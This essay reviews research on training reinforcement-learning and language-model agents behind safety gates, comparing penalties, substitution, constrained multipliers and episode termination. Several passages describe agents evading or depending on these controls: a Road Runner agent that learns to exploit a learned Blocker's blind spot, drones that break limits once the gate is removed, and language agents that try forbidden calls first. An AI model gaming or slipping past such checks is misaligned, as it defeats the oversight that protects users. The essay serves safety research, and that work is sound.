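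A call-level penalty needs a verdict on each call, which the gate already provides, and some gates give more than a yes or no. The guard model in *ToolSafe* (2026) takes the user's request, the history and the proposed call as input. It checks whether the request is harmful and whether the call is linked to an attack by a third party, then puts the call in one of three safety classes. A trainer could penalize calls in the middle class less than calls in the worst one.

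### A very bad reward and no movement

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes an early protocol for penalizing blocked actions. In its example, an agent moves through a grid with a goal worth +1 and pits of lava worth −200. When the agent tries to step into lava, a human overseer sends no action to the environment. The agent stays in the same square and receives a reward of −200 or worse. It isn't told that anyone intervened, so the penalty looks to it like a feature of the grid.

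Abel and colleagues say that the protocol prevents catastrophes while preserving the optimal policy. The reason is easy to see with a discount factor $\gamma$ and $V^*(s)$ for the best achievable value from state $s$. Proposing a blocked action earns $r_{\text{bad}}$ and leaves the agent where it was, one step later, so it is worse than the best action whenever

$$r_{\text{bad}} + \gamma V^*(s) < V^*(s), \quad \text{that is,} \quad r_{\text{bad}} < (1-\gamma)\,V^*(s)$$

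If the state is worth 10 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, any reward below 1 is low enough to discourage the blocked action. An exact learner doesn't need an extreme penalty, because staying put already delays later rewards. In the second experiment, where a simulated taxi may not drop its passenger in the wrong place, the penalty is only 0.01.

The argument assumes that the overseer never blocks the best action. Abel and colleagues show how an overseer with imperfect knowledge can ensure this. If the overseer's estimate of each action's value is off by at most $\beta$, the best action may look $\beta$ worse than it is and another action $\beta$ better, so the best action's estimate is at most $2\beta$ below the highest estimate. An overseer who blocks only actions whose estimates are more than $2\beta$ below the highest will therefore never block the best action. The overseer may still allow actions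 whose true value is up to $4\beta$ below the best. Abel and colleagues state that bound for the agent's whole policy, but their proof establishes it only for a single action, and losses can add up over many steps.

They tested the protocol on a simplified Pong with a speed limit for the paddle, using TRPO, a policy-gradient method that preceded PPO. A program acted as the overseer. Over 16 trials, the agent with blocking did much better early on. After 400,000 actions the unblocked agent was performing almost as well, but its total return over the whole run was about five times worse. This comparison measures the benefit of blocking but doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, since no agent had its actions blocked without one.

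A reward of −200 is much less suitable for GRPO with one reward per rollout than for a tabular Q-learner, which assigns it to one action in one state. In the four-rollout example, the advantages of A and D would be +1.005 and +0.995, so the update would hardly distinguish passing the tests from failing them in rollouts that avoided the gate.

### Letting a target rate set the penalty

Developers may find it hard to say what a block should cost but easier to say how often they will tolerate one. Constrained RL starts from that second number. The trainer maximizes the task reward $J_R$ while keeping the average cost $J_C$, here the share of rollouts with a block, at or below a target $d$. A multiplier $\lambda$ takes the place of the fixed penalty:

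$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

After each batch the trainer adjusts the multiplier by the amount of the violation:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

If the target block rate is 2%, the measured rate is 12% and the step size $\eta$ is 2, the multiplier rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Once the block rate drops below 2%, the multiplier starts to fall and the task regains weight in the update. A fixed penalty stays the same size however rare blocks become.

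Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combined this method with GRPO and encountered the same problem with the shared denominator as in the four-rollout example. If the trainer adds the penalty to the reward and then normalizes the sum, changing one multiplier also changes the effective weight of the task and of every other constraint. Girgis and colleagues instead normalize the task reward and each cost separately within the group before combining them using the multipliers.

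An agent in a grid world with lava and a battery to keep charged was allowed violations in 1% of cases. Under joint normalization, violations fell almost to zero early and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small, because normalization had made their effective weights larger and noisier. Separate normalization let the agent use its 1% allowance and gave steadier results across five runs.

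The larger test trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes. The benchmark scores each scene from 0 to 1 and gives a 0 for a serious violation, such as an at-fault collision.

| Training method | Score on real scenes | Score on harder synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, zero reward after any serious violation | 0.612 | 0.381 |
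| GRPO, hand-tuned fixed weights, separate normalization | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| GRPO, multipliers, joint normalization | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| GRPO, multipliers, separate normalization | 0.774 | 0.516 |

Both fixed schemes in the table left the model worse than before the RL training. Girgis and colleagues attribute the zero-reward rule's poor result to lost information, since a plan with one violation earns the same as a plan with several. With multipliers and separate normalization, progress along the route fell from 0.836 to 0.796 on real scenes. PPO with multipliers scored 0.536 on the synthetic scenes, slightly better than their own method. These results all come from driving without a gate, so they support adjusting the penalty but provide little evidence about blocked tool calls.

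Separate normalization doesn't remove the problem with rollout D. The task score and the block score both have a standard deviation of 0.5 in that group, so D's combined advantage is $-1+\lambda$, which is positive when $\lambda$ exceeds 1. The multiplier makes this less likely only when it falls, which happens once blocks are rare enough.

If the target $d$ is zero, $J_C - d$ is never negative, so the multiplier can only rise or stay where it is. In *CAPO*, Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of multiplier to rewrite an agent's instructions. They saw a related effect when they tightened a limit on tool use. The multiplier climbed, then levelled off at a high value once the search could no longer find instructions that met the limit.

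A single multiplier also has the same value in every situation. In *BEE* (2026), where robots learn from human corrections, the multiplier depends on the state. During training it stayed near zero where the policy already agreed with the correction and grew large where they conflicted. A single value would have been too high in the first case and too low in the second.

### Evidence from language-model agents

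The clearest numbers on penalty size for tool-using language models come from Dong and colleagues, though the penalties were for using too many tools and for passing customers to a human, and no gate was involved. As a comparison for their own method, they trained agents with GRPO on simulated customer service. The loose setting had weights of 1 on excess tool calls and 2.5 on requests for a human, and the strict setting had weights of 2 and 4. The results for Qwen3-32B, an open model, were:

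| Domain | Tasks solved: before, loose, strict (%) | Excess tool calls: before, loose, strict (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 15, 15, 0 | 233, 144, 95 |
| Retail | 45, 30, 12.5 | 88, 55, 13 |
| Telecom | 25, 17.5, 2.5 | 124, 32, −17 |

In the telecom domain under strict penalties, the agent made fewer calls than the reference solution and met every limit Dong and colleagues had set, but it solved almost nothing, much as in rollout D. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, light penalties raised the airline score from 0 to 30%, while strict ones brought it back to 15%. Across both models and all three domains, strict penalties never led to more solved tasks than light ones. In Qwen3-8B's airline tasks, requests for a human rose from 20% to 60% under strict penalties, even though these requests were penalized more heavily.

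There was no GRPO run without penalties, so part of the drop from the starting scores may come from the training itself. The comparison between loose and strict is less affected by this problem. The test sets also look small, since scores change in steps of 2.5 or 5 points, but a few unlucky tasks are unlikely to explain a fall from 30% to 12.5% or from 17.5% to 2.5%.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that uniform charges for tool calls cause this kind of avoidance, especially if they are strong early in training, before the agent has found out what the tools are good for. Their alternative, EAPO, lowers the charge on hard questions. For each question the trainer samples 16 rollouts. In at least two of them the prompt forbids tools and the system refuses to run any call the model attempts, which shows whether the model can manage without them. The difficulty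 $d(q)$ is the share of the 16 that got the question wrong, and the reward $R_i$ of rollout $i$ becomes

$$\tilde{R}_i = \big[d(q) + (1-d(q))\,e^{-\beta(c_i - c_{\min})}\big]\,R_i$$

where $c_i$ is its number of tool calls, $c_{\min}$ is the lowest number among the correct rollouts, and $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty. With $\beta=1$, a correct rollout that made two calls more than necessary keeps 35% of its reward if 12 of the 16 were correct, and 89% if only two were.

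Compared with plain GRPO on nine mathematics and question-answering benchmarks, EAPO raised the average scores of three models by 7 to 10% in relative terms and cut tool calls by 18 to 25%. With Qwen2.5-7B, calls fell from 2.87 to 2.08 per question on question answering but hardly changed on mathematics. When Chen, Tang and colleagues removed the reward adjustment, calls on one question-answering benchmark rose from 1.99 to 3.49 and the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 54.1 to 51.2. Accuracy also fell when they set $\beta$ too high.

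These results show that a penalty scaled to difficulty can reduce the number of calls without lowering accuracy. They leave open whether a uniform penalty would have done worse, because the experiments didn't include OTC, the uniform-penalty method the paper criticizes.

EAPO's formula would need changes before a trainer could use it for blocked calls. Because it multiplies the reward, a wrong answer that earned 0 still earns 0 however many calls the agent made. This keeps a failed rollout from ever ranking above a successful one, so it avoids the problem with D. But it also means that forbidden calls cost nothing on tasks the agent fails. That is reasonable for wasteful searches and unreasonable for attempts to delete someone's files. (The formula misbehaves with negative rewards, too. EAPO gives −1 for badly formatted output, and multiplying by a factor below 1 makes that punishment milder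 for rollouts with more calls.)

Penalties for misbehaviour don't always reduce task performance. *AgentLTL* (2026) checks an agent's calls against rules about their order and number, and adds the weighted share of rules it obeyed to the GRPO reward. Compliance and accuracy improved together over training. Obeying these rules probably also helps the agent reach the answer, because they describe how to do the task, unlike a rule against unapproved packages.

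### Ranking whole attempts

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* compares rollouts with each other instead of setting a fixed penalty. The trainer samples four rollouts of a task, and a language model judge picks the safer and more appropriate one in each pair. A win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, so each rollout scores between 0 and 3. GRPO then normalizes these scores as usual. Smaller reward terms encourage correct formatting and discourage long turns.

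The judge can distinguish between behaviors that a count of blocked actions would treat the same. Suppose a web page contains a planted instruction to enter the user's password on another site. One agent refuses at once. Another follows the instruction as far as the login form and then stops. If the gate only checks whether a password is sent, it blocks neither agent, so neither is penalized. A judge that reads both transcripts can score the early refusal higher.

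Training on about 2,000 tasks with a judge that compared pairs of rollouts halved Qwen2.5-7B's harm score on a separate benchmark, from 0.18 to 0.09. When the judge scored each rollout separately, the harm score fell only to 0.14. The model also refused fewer harmful tasks (79% rather than 87%), and planted instructions succeeded more often (51% of the time rather than 42%). This comparison covers one model and only judge-based rewards, so it doesn't show how a fixed penalty per block would have performed.

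The effect on harmless tasks depended on the model's initial refusal rate. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's refusals of these tasks rose from 13% to 23%, while Phi-4's fell from 43% to 19%. Phi-4's refusals of harmful tasks also fell, from 94% to 88%.

Ranking also requires a choice between B, a blocked attempt that succeeded, and D, a clean one that failed. If the judge ranks the four rollouts A, B, D, C, their scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, exactly as with a penalty of 0.5. If it prefers D to B, the advantages are exactly those for a penalty of 2. Whoever writes the judge's instructions is still making this choice, and a judge told to put safety first may well choose D.

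### Penalties on harmless calls

A penalty applies to whatever the gate detects, and the gate can miss harmful calls. In *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, models kept attempting tool calls without the tag that triggered the penalty. The gate can also flag harmless calls, in which case the agent is penalized for them.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) gives some idea of how often this happens. It uses 20 fixed rules to flag forbidden calls by agents in finance, healthcare, education and law. The rules flagged 1.4 to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model. Some of those calls may have been real mistakes, such as requesting protected data the agent didn't need. But one kind of rule matches suspicious words, including "contraindicated", which an agent has good reason to write when checking whether a drug is safe for a patient.

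As training makes forbidden calls rarer, a 2% rate of wrong blocks accounts for a larger share of the penalties. If 50 of 1,000 rollouts contain a forbidden call, and the gate catches all 50 but wrongly blocks 2% of the rest, it makes 50 correct blocks and 19 wrong ones. When training has reduced the forbidden calls to 5, the gate still makes about 20 wrong blocks, so four out of five penalties are for harmless behaviour.

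A multiplier can make this worse. If the target is 1% and the gate wrongly blocks 2%, the block rate stays above the target even after the agent has stopped making forbidden calls. The multiplier keeps rising until it reaches a cap or the agent gives up enough harmless calls to meet the target. The target therefore has to be above the gate's error rate, so someone has to measure that rate first. Separate normalization adds to the pressure because it magnifies rare events. If the gate blocks one rollout in a group of 16, that rollout's block score is 3.9 standard deviations above the mean.

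What the agent learns from a wrongly blocked call depends on whether it needed that call. If another route exists, the agent takes it and loses little. If the call was the only way to finish the task, the gate has blocked the best action, and the guarantee from Abel and colleagues no longer applies. In the four-rollout example, suppose the install in B came from a good source that nobody had added to the approved list. A rollout-level penalty of 2 then discourages the sensible attempt in B and reinforces the failure in D.

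Correcting the list later may not undo this. GRPO learns only from calls the model makes, so if training has driven the probability of the install close to zero, the model will rarely try it and won't learn that it now works. The developer would have to prompt the agent to try the call again or train it on examples. If a gate wrongly refuses a call only in a deployed system, fixing the rule solves the problem, but an agent trained with a penalty for that call may keep avoiding it after the fix.

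## Does punishment or replacement do better in safe-RL experiments?

Researchers have tried penalties and substitutes on grid worlds, video games and drones, and which works better depends on whether they test the trained agent with the gate on or off. Testing with the gate on measures how well the agent and the gate work together, while testing with it off measures what the agent has learned to do by itself. Penalties make a modest difference with the gate on and sometimes a large one with it off. But agents trained with both a gate and penalties still broke the rules once the gate was removed.

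Few of the experiments compare punishment directly with replacement. In most of them, every gated agent has its unsafe actions replaced or ruled out, and the researchers vary whether the agent is also penalized. One study on Atari games instead penalizes both groups of agents in its main comparison and gives only one group a gate.

### Performance with the gate on

Alshiekh and colleagues published one of the earliest such comparisons in 2017. A robot in a 15-by-9 grid had to visit two coloured regions in a set order without hitting a wall or an opponent that circled the centre. The robot used tabular Q-learning, and the gate replaced its unsafe moves. It submitted one move at a time in some runs and a ranked list of three in others. An unsafe move earned either a penalty or the same reward as its replacement.

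Only the robot that submitted three ranked moves and received no penalty found the optimal path. The robots with penalties settled on worse routes, and so did the one that submitted single moves without a penalty, so the length of the list mattered too. In a second grid, 9 by 9, the robot was not allowed to stand on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. There, a robot with three ranked moves reached the maximum reward despite penalties, while a robot with large penalties and no gate did not.

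Alshiekh and colleagues also trained a deep Q-learner to steer a simulated car around a block. With a gate and no penalties, the car never crashed and learned faster than a car without a gate, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the gate enforced its rules without changing the score.

Krasowski and colleagues tested the four learning records on a wider range of algorithms. Their agents had to balance a pendulum and hold a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) steady against random disturbances. The algorithms were TD3 and SAC (off-policy methods for continuous actions), DQN (Q-learning with a neural network), and two versions of PPO. Each configuration ran with ten random seeds.

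On the quadrotor, the harder task, agents trained with the penalty record earned the highest reward and triggered the gate least often. This held whether the gate replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one or projected it to the nearest safe one. These agents also beat the average of the agents trained with no gate, and a constant penalty for each intervention was enough to produce these results.

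Training on the substituted action helped when the gate used projection. With replacement, it lowered the reward, whether the trainer recorded the substitute alone or alongside the penalised proposal. This drop was clearest with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a replacement is usually further from what the policy would have done than a projection is, so the data fits PPO's on-policy assumption less well. The choice of substitute may matter too. Krasowski and colleagues report that Ceusters and colleagues (2023), who trained agents to manage energy systems, got better results from a fixed fallback controller than from random safe actions.

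Neither study shows much about how large a penalty should be. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) varied the penalty's size by a factor of a thousand. They used PPO to train a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. Their gate plans 20 steps ahead and changes an unsafe command as little as possible. The position limits are 5% tighter than the figure, so the gate intervenes even when the drone follows the path exactly. The penalty is a weight multiplied by the squared size of the correction. The learner records the command it proposed. The gated agents also start each training episode in a state from which the gate can keep them safe.

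Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did five training runs in each setting and tested them from 100 starting points. The highest possible return was 250, not counting penalties. With the gate on, the agents trained with weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 scored 212.6, 214.1, 210.7 and 202.4. Agents trained without a gate scored 200.2 with no penalties and 210.3 with the best fixed penalty for breaking a limit. The best gated agent beat the best agent trained on penalties alone by less than 2%, and the spread of scores within each setting was about 14 points.

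The gate made a much larger difference during training. Ungated agents broke a limit in 67 to 83% of training steps, compared with about 0.2% for gated agents. The gated agents also needed fewer attempts to become competent. However, each training step took about five times as long because the gate had to solve a planning problem.

Results were similar when the agents flew a real drone with the gate on. The agent trained with neither gate nor penalties scored 263.5 out of a possible 375, the one trained with penalties alone scored 311.7, and the best one trained with the gate scored 316.1. Penalties alone brought nearly all of the improvement in the final score, but the agent had to break the limits many times in simulation to learn from the penalties.

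### Why the experiments disagree about penalties

The best robot in the 15 by 9 grid paid no penalties, while the best quadrotor agents did. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the penalised agents trained on different records. Alshiekh and colleagues always give the executed action its own update. Their penalised robot therefore learned from something close to the "both" record, which also did badly with replacement on the quadrotor. The record that won on the quadrotor, a penalised proposal with no separate update for the substitute, has no counterpart in the grid world. (This can't be the whole explanation. On the quadrotor the damage was most prominent with PPO, and the robot used Q-learning, which tolerates off-policy data.)

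The experiments also differ in whether the agent submits a ranked list of actions. A robot that ranks three unsafe moves above a safe one, without being penalized for them, can record one good reward in four entries of its table. With penalties, only the entry for the executed move gives information about the goal. The quadrotor agents proposed one action at a time, so that experiment doesn't test whether a penalty would cancel the benefit of a list.

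In theory the penalty should not have changed the robot's best route. The robot can choose safe moves directly and avoid every penalty, so the optimal path earns the same reward with or without penalties. The worse route it learned must therefore come from the learning process. Alshiekh and colleagues offer no explanation. The opponent may be the cause, because it makes a step unsafe at some moments and safe at others. If the robot's table didn't separate these cases, a step that was usually best would sometimes incur a penalty, which would lower its average value.

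A penalty changes one entry in a table of estimates, but in a neural network it also changes the estimates for similar actions. This probably helps on the quadrotor, where a thrust close to an unsafe one is often unsafe too, and the penalty pushes the policy back towards the safe range. In a grid, by contrast, a forbidden step north implies nothing about a step east.

The size of the penalty could also explain the disagreement. On the drone, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 reduced the return by about 5%. Alshiekh and colleagues don't report the size of their penalty, so readers can't tell from the paper whether it was too large.

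For agents built on neural networks, the quadrotor results deserve more weight. They cover five algorithms with ten seeds each, whereas the grid-world comparison covers one tabular learner, with no mention of repeated runs. Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need a more carefully tuned penalty, and that agents might exploit it.

### A theorem about training behind a perfect gate

These results don't show whether a gate without penalties limits what an agent can eventually achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that it does not under certain conditions.

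They start with the largest set of states in which the agent can stay safe forever, written $\Omega^*$. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent inside that set. A perfect gate $\phi$ then has two properties in every state $s$ in the set:

$$\phi(s,a) \text{ is always safe}, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \text{ whenever } a \text{ is safe}$$

So the gate never lets an unsafe action through and never interferes with a safe one. Oh and colleagues treat this gate as part of the environment and let the agent learn as usual. They prove that the agent never leaves the safe set, however badly it is doing, and that any algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks of this type also converges behind the gate. They also prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value behind the gate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best value any safe policy can achieve, as long as it still runs through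 the same gate.

The best value an agent can achieve behind the gate equals the value of the best safe policy. The gate never changes that policy's actions, so the policy earns as much behind the gate as it would without one, and the best value behind the gate is at least that high. It can't be higher, because only safe actions run whatever the agent proposes, so the agent and gate together behave like some safe policy.

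By the same reasoning, adding a penalty doesn't change the best achievable value, because a policy that proposes only safe actions never incurs it. As in the earlier single-decision example, the penalty only breaks the tie between proposing the right action and relying on the gate to supply it. So in the ideal case, penalties change what the agent would do without the gate, but not its final performance with the gate on.

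In the quadrotor and drone experiments, penalties improved performance with the gate on. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what algorithms known to converge eventually learn. Real training runs stop before that point, and deep networks have few convergence guarantees. Penalties can help an agent reach a good policy sooner even if they aren't needed in the limit.

The conditions are strict. Every training episode must start inside the safe set. Rewards must be bounded, and the environment, rewards and gate must stay the same over time. The deployed agent needs the same gate it trained with. The gate must also block every unsafe action and no safe ones. If it wrongly blocks a safe action worth 10 and the best remaining action is worth 8, training converges to 8, however long it runs. Oh and colleagues also report that in experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated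 robot tasks, the gated agents broke no rules during training and matched or beat agents without a gate.

### What the agents do once the gate is gone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew their simulated drones with the gate off. The next table compares the returns.

| Training | Return with the gate on | Return with the gate off |
|---|---|---|
| No gate, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No gate, penalty of 0.1 per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 |
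| Gate, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Gate, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Gate, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Gate, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The agent with the highest return with the gate on was nearly useless without it. A small penalty did not push PPO towards commands that worked by themselves, so it learned commands that worked after the gate had corrected them. Increasing the penalty weight tenfold removed this dependence on average and lowered the return with the gate on by less than 2%. Some flights still went badly with the gate off, where scores at weight 10 vary by about 50 points. Agents trained without a gate had a milder version of the opposite problem and flew better without one.

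With the gate off, agents from every setting broke the limits, even those whose return didn't change. Larger penalties reduced violations but never eliminated them. A developer who checked only the return of the agent trained with a weight of 10 might wrongly conclude that it no longer needed the gate.

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same question in a two-player version of Snake. Each snake moves through a maze of corridors and wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by cutting off its opponent. At every crossing, the gate calculates the probability that each corridor leads to a collision within the next several steps and closes any corridor where that probability exceeds a chosen limit. The snake picks from the corridors that remain, so this gate masks actions rather than replacing them.

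In some runs the gate also gave the snake a reward of −100 for every closed corridor. This penalty is broader than the ones discussed so far because it covers actions the snake never proposed. The snake can learn at a single crossing that several corridors are dangerous, without entering any of them.

Könighofer and colleagues trained DQN agents on a snake game for 270,000 steps, with rewards that encouraged risky attacks on the other snake. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a gate and 1,000 with a gate that closed any corridor whose risk exceeded 1%.

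| Training | Games won without the gate | Games won with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 870 | 913 |
| Gate at 1% risk, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Gate at 1% risk, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Gate at 50% risk, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the gate on, the agents perform almost equally well. The largest gap is 19 games, which chance could easily produce in samples of this size. Without the gate, penalties recovered 78 of the 172 wins lost by the agent trained behind the same gate, a difference too large to be luck in the games themselves. However, the table seems to describe one trained agent per setting, so differences between training runs could explain some of that gap.

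The snake that trained without a gate did best by itself because it had learned from many collisions. Könighofer and colleagues think the penalties taught less because they came too early. A gated snake loses points for a turn that could lead to a collision several steps later, while an ungated snake loses points at the collision itself. The early penalty may make it harder to learn what is wrong with the turn. A gated snake also rarely comes close to a crash, so it gets little practice at escaping one.

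The agent trained with the stricter gate was better prepared, even though the gate gave the same −100 for a corridor with a 2% risk as for one where a crash was almost certain. A second snake, rewarded for eating apples but not for cutting off its opponent, showed a similar pattern. When the agents ran without the gate, the one that had also trained without it had the fewest collisions. Penalties from the strict gate noticeably reduced collisions. The agent trained with penalties from the 50% gate failed to learn the safety rules, as did the one trained with no penalties.

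### Penalties that the agent forgets

In the drone and Snake tests, training had stopped by the time the gate came off. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when the gate is removed but training and the penalties continue. They defined one event as a catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

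In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a person watched each agent for the first four and a half hours and blocked every catastrophic action. The researchers used these decisions to train a neural network, the Blocker, which then took over the blocking. When an action was blocked in Pong, the paddle moved up instead. In Space Invaders the ship made the same move without firing, and in Road Runner the agent had to choose again. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action. The comparison agents received the same kind of penalty for causing a catastrophe, but nothing blocked their actions.

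Agents with neither a gate nor penalties caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents with both caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. Agents with penalties alone caused far fewer than 10,000, but their catastrophe rate didn't appear to be falling to zero in any game. The gated agents also seemed to learn faster and scored much better overall. Because no agent had a gate without penalties, the experiment can't separate their effects.

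In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty for a catastrophe exceeded the most an agent could earn in a whole episode, so an agent could never gain by causing one. To find out why agents kept trying, Saunders and colleagues counted how often a Pong agent with a working gate attempted a catastrophe. They varied whether the agent was still learning and whether it sampled its actions at random from its policy or always took the most probable one.

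| Still learning? | How it picks actions | Attempted catastrophes per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Samples | 0.012 |
| Yes | Most probable action | 0.079 |
| No | Samples | 0.003 |
| No | Most probable action | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, but stopping the learning did. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the cause is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it trains on new data. Once an agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience no longer contains penalties. Updates about other parts of the game keep changing the network, and eventually the forbidden action looks attractive again. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

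(It may seem odd that the agent without randomness made more attempts while it was learning. A plausible reason is that when forgetting pushes a forbidden action into first place, this agent takes it every time, while an agent that samples takes it only sometimes.)

The gate matters here for a different reason than in the theorem. When the agent proposes a forbidden action, it receives the penalty but the action never reaches the game, so the agent gets an occasional reminder without causing a catastrophe. With penalties alone, each reminder requires a real catastrophe.

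### A learned gate, and an agent that found its blind spots

The Blocker's failure in Road Runner is relevant to other gates based on machine learning. Agents in this game sometimes discover that dying at the right moment lets them repeat part of the first level, where points are easier to get than on the second. The task reward therefore favours the deaths that the gate is supposed to prevent.

An early version of the Blocker worked well at first, but after 16 million frames, deaths rose almost to the level of an agent without a Blocker. The agent had learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for its pursuer. This position looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, so the Blocker failed to prevent the agent's death. The agent explored at random, and training reinforced whatever got past the Blocker and earned points. The penalty didn't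 discourage this because it applied only when the Blocker flagged an action as dangerous.

Saunders and colleagues then reviewed the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels, and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, or one in every 10,000 frames. An agent with no gate died 50 times as often, at 0.005 per frame.

The Pong Blocker did better, stopping every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by several agents it had not trained on, including one that Saunders and colleagues had first rewarded for entering it. But this catastrophe was very simple, and the Blocker needed only about 120 examples of it.

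Penalties can make examples of catastrophes hard to collect, because the agent learns to avoid them. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labeling time by multiplying the time per label by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, only about one observation in 100,000 showed one, and collecting the same number of examples would have taken about 110 days. In Space Invaders, an agent that had been penalized for shooting the left barrier stayed to the left of it and never went near the other two. The researchers had to start some episodes in other places, because waiting for the agent to get there would have taken an estimated 70 hours.

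### How far the results carry over to language-model agents

No controlled experiment seems to have compared penalizing a language-model agent's blocked tool calls with replacing them yet. The nearest evidence comes from the experiments with games and drones, and there are reasons to expect that the effects in language models could be either weaker or stronger.

The learners in these experiments started with no knowledge of danger. Saunders and colleagues point out that such an agent avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. A language model has read a great deal about deleted files and stolen passwords, so it may avoid many forbidden calls before RL begins and could depend less on its gate than the snake did. It loses this advantage when a rule is local, because it can't know from its reading which package sources a particular company has approved.

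Some of the successful methods cannot be used when actions are open-ended. The Snake gate could attach a penalty to every closed corridor because a crossing has only a few, but there are too many forbidden shell commands to do the same for each one. The drone's penalty grew with the size of the correction, which is hard to arrange for a shell command. A trainer can therefore penalize only the commands that the model writes. How well the model then learns to avoid other commands with the same effect depends on the network, and none of these experiments measured anything comparable.

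A language-model agent can also remember a refusal. The drone picks its next command from its position and motion, and the snake picks its move from the map, so neither has a record that the gate intervened. If the transcript shows a refusal, a language model can change its behaviour for the rest of the task without any update to its weights. It could learn to try the forbidden call first and take the approved route only after a refusal. This policy would complete the task with one wasted call while the gate is on, but the forbidden call would run if the gate were off. Proposing an action and having the gate substitute it are also no longer equivalent, because they leave different transcripts, which can lead to different decisions later.

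Group-relative updates could make forgetting worse. If a model attempts a forbidden call in 1% of rollouts and GRPO samples groups of 16, about 85% of the groups contain no attempt ($0.99^{16} \approx 0.85$), so the penalty contributes nothing to their updates. At a rate of 0.1%, this rises to 98%. Meanwhile the task reward keeps changing the model, as it did in Pong. GRPO's pull towards the reference model may slow the drift, but it helps only if the reference model already avoided the call. Developers can check for forgetting by counting blocked proposals throughout training, and can keep training on some tasks where the agent is likely to make them.

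The warning about substituted actions probably carries over best to tool-using agents, because it depends on the on-policy assumption that PPO and GRPO share, not on the task. The poor quadrotor results involved actions of only one or two numbers. A replacement command many tokens long could be far less likely under the model's policy.

Gates for language-model agents are also far from the perfect gate in Oh and colleagues' theorem. A model that judges tool calls is a learned classifier, like the Blocker, and it will block some safe calls and allow some unsafe ones. Its developers may also retrain it during a run, or deploy the agent behind a different set of rules. In that last case, the agent has learned to work with a gate it no longer has. The drone that scored 214 with its gate and 31 without it is a better guide to this risk than the theorem.

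## What does ending the episode at a blocked action teach?

When a trainer ends the episode at a blocked action, the agent loses whatever it could still have earned. If continuing from state $s$ is worth $V(s)$ on average, and the trainer gives a reward of $r_{\text{end}}$ when it stops the episode, then the block costs the agent

$$V(s) - r_{\text{end}}$$

Termination is an implicit penalty even if the trainer subtracts nothing, and its size depends on how likely the agent was to succeed. Suppose a coding agent receives a reward of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if a blocked action ends the episode. If it had a 60% chance of success before the block, termination lowers its expected reward by 0.6. If its chance was 2%, the loss is only 0.02, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid forbidden calls on the tasks it finds hardest.

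The timing of the block matters too. An agent may have already repaired the code when it tries a forbidden command. If the trainer then runs the tests on the files as they stand, the rollout still gets a reward of 1, so the block doesn't lower the reward.

### When triggering the gate pays

The formula can also come out negative. Trainers sometimes charge a small amount per step to keep rollouts short. With 20 steps left at a cost of 0.1 each and a 30% chance of earning 1, continuing is worth

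$$0.3 \times 1 - 20 \times 0.1 = -1.7$$

Continuing is worth −1.7, so ending the episode with a reward of 0 leaves the agent 1.7 better off, and training favours the forbidden call that ends it. Even an ending reward of −1 is 0.7 better than continuing. If the chance of success stays at 30%, the agent would gain from an ending worth 0 when more than three steps remain and lose from one when fewer remain.

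A language-model agent can usually end an episode harmlessly at any time by giving a final answer. If a wrong answer and a blocked action both earn 0, the agent has no special reason to trigger the gate. The perverse incentive returns if the trainer gives −1 for a wrong answer and 0 for an episode that ended at a block.

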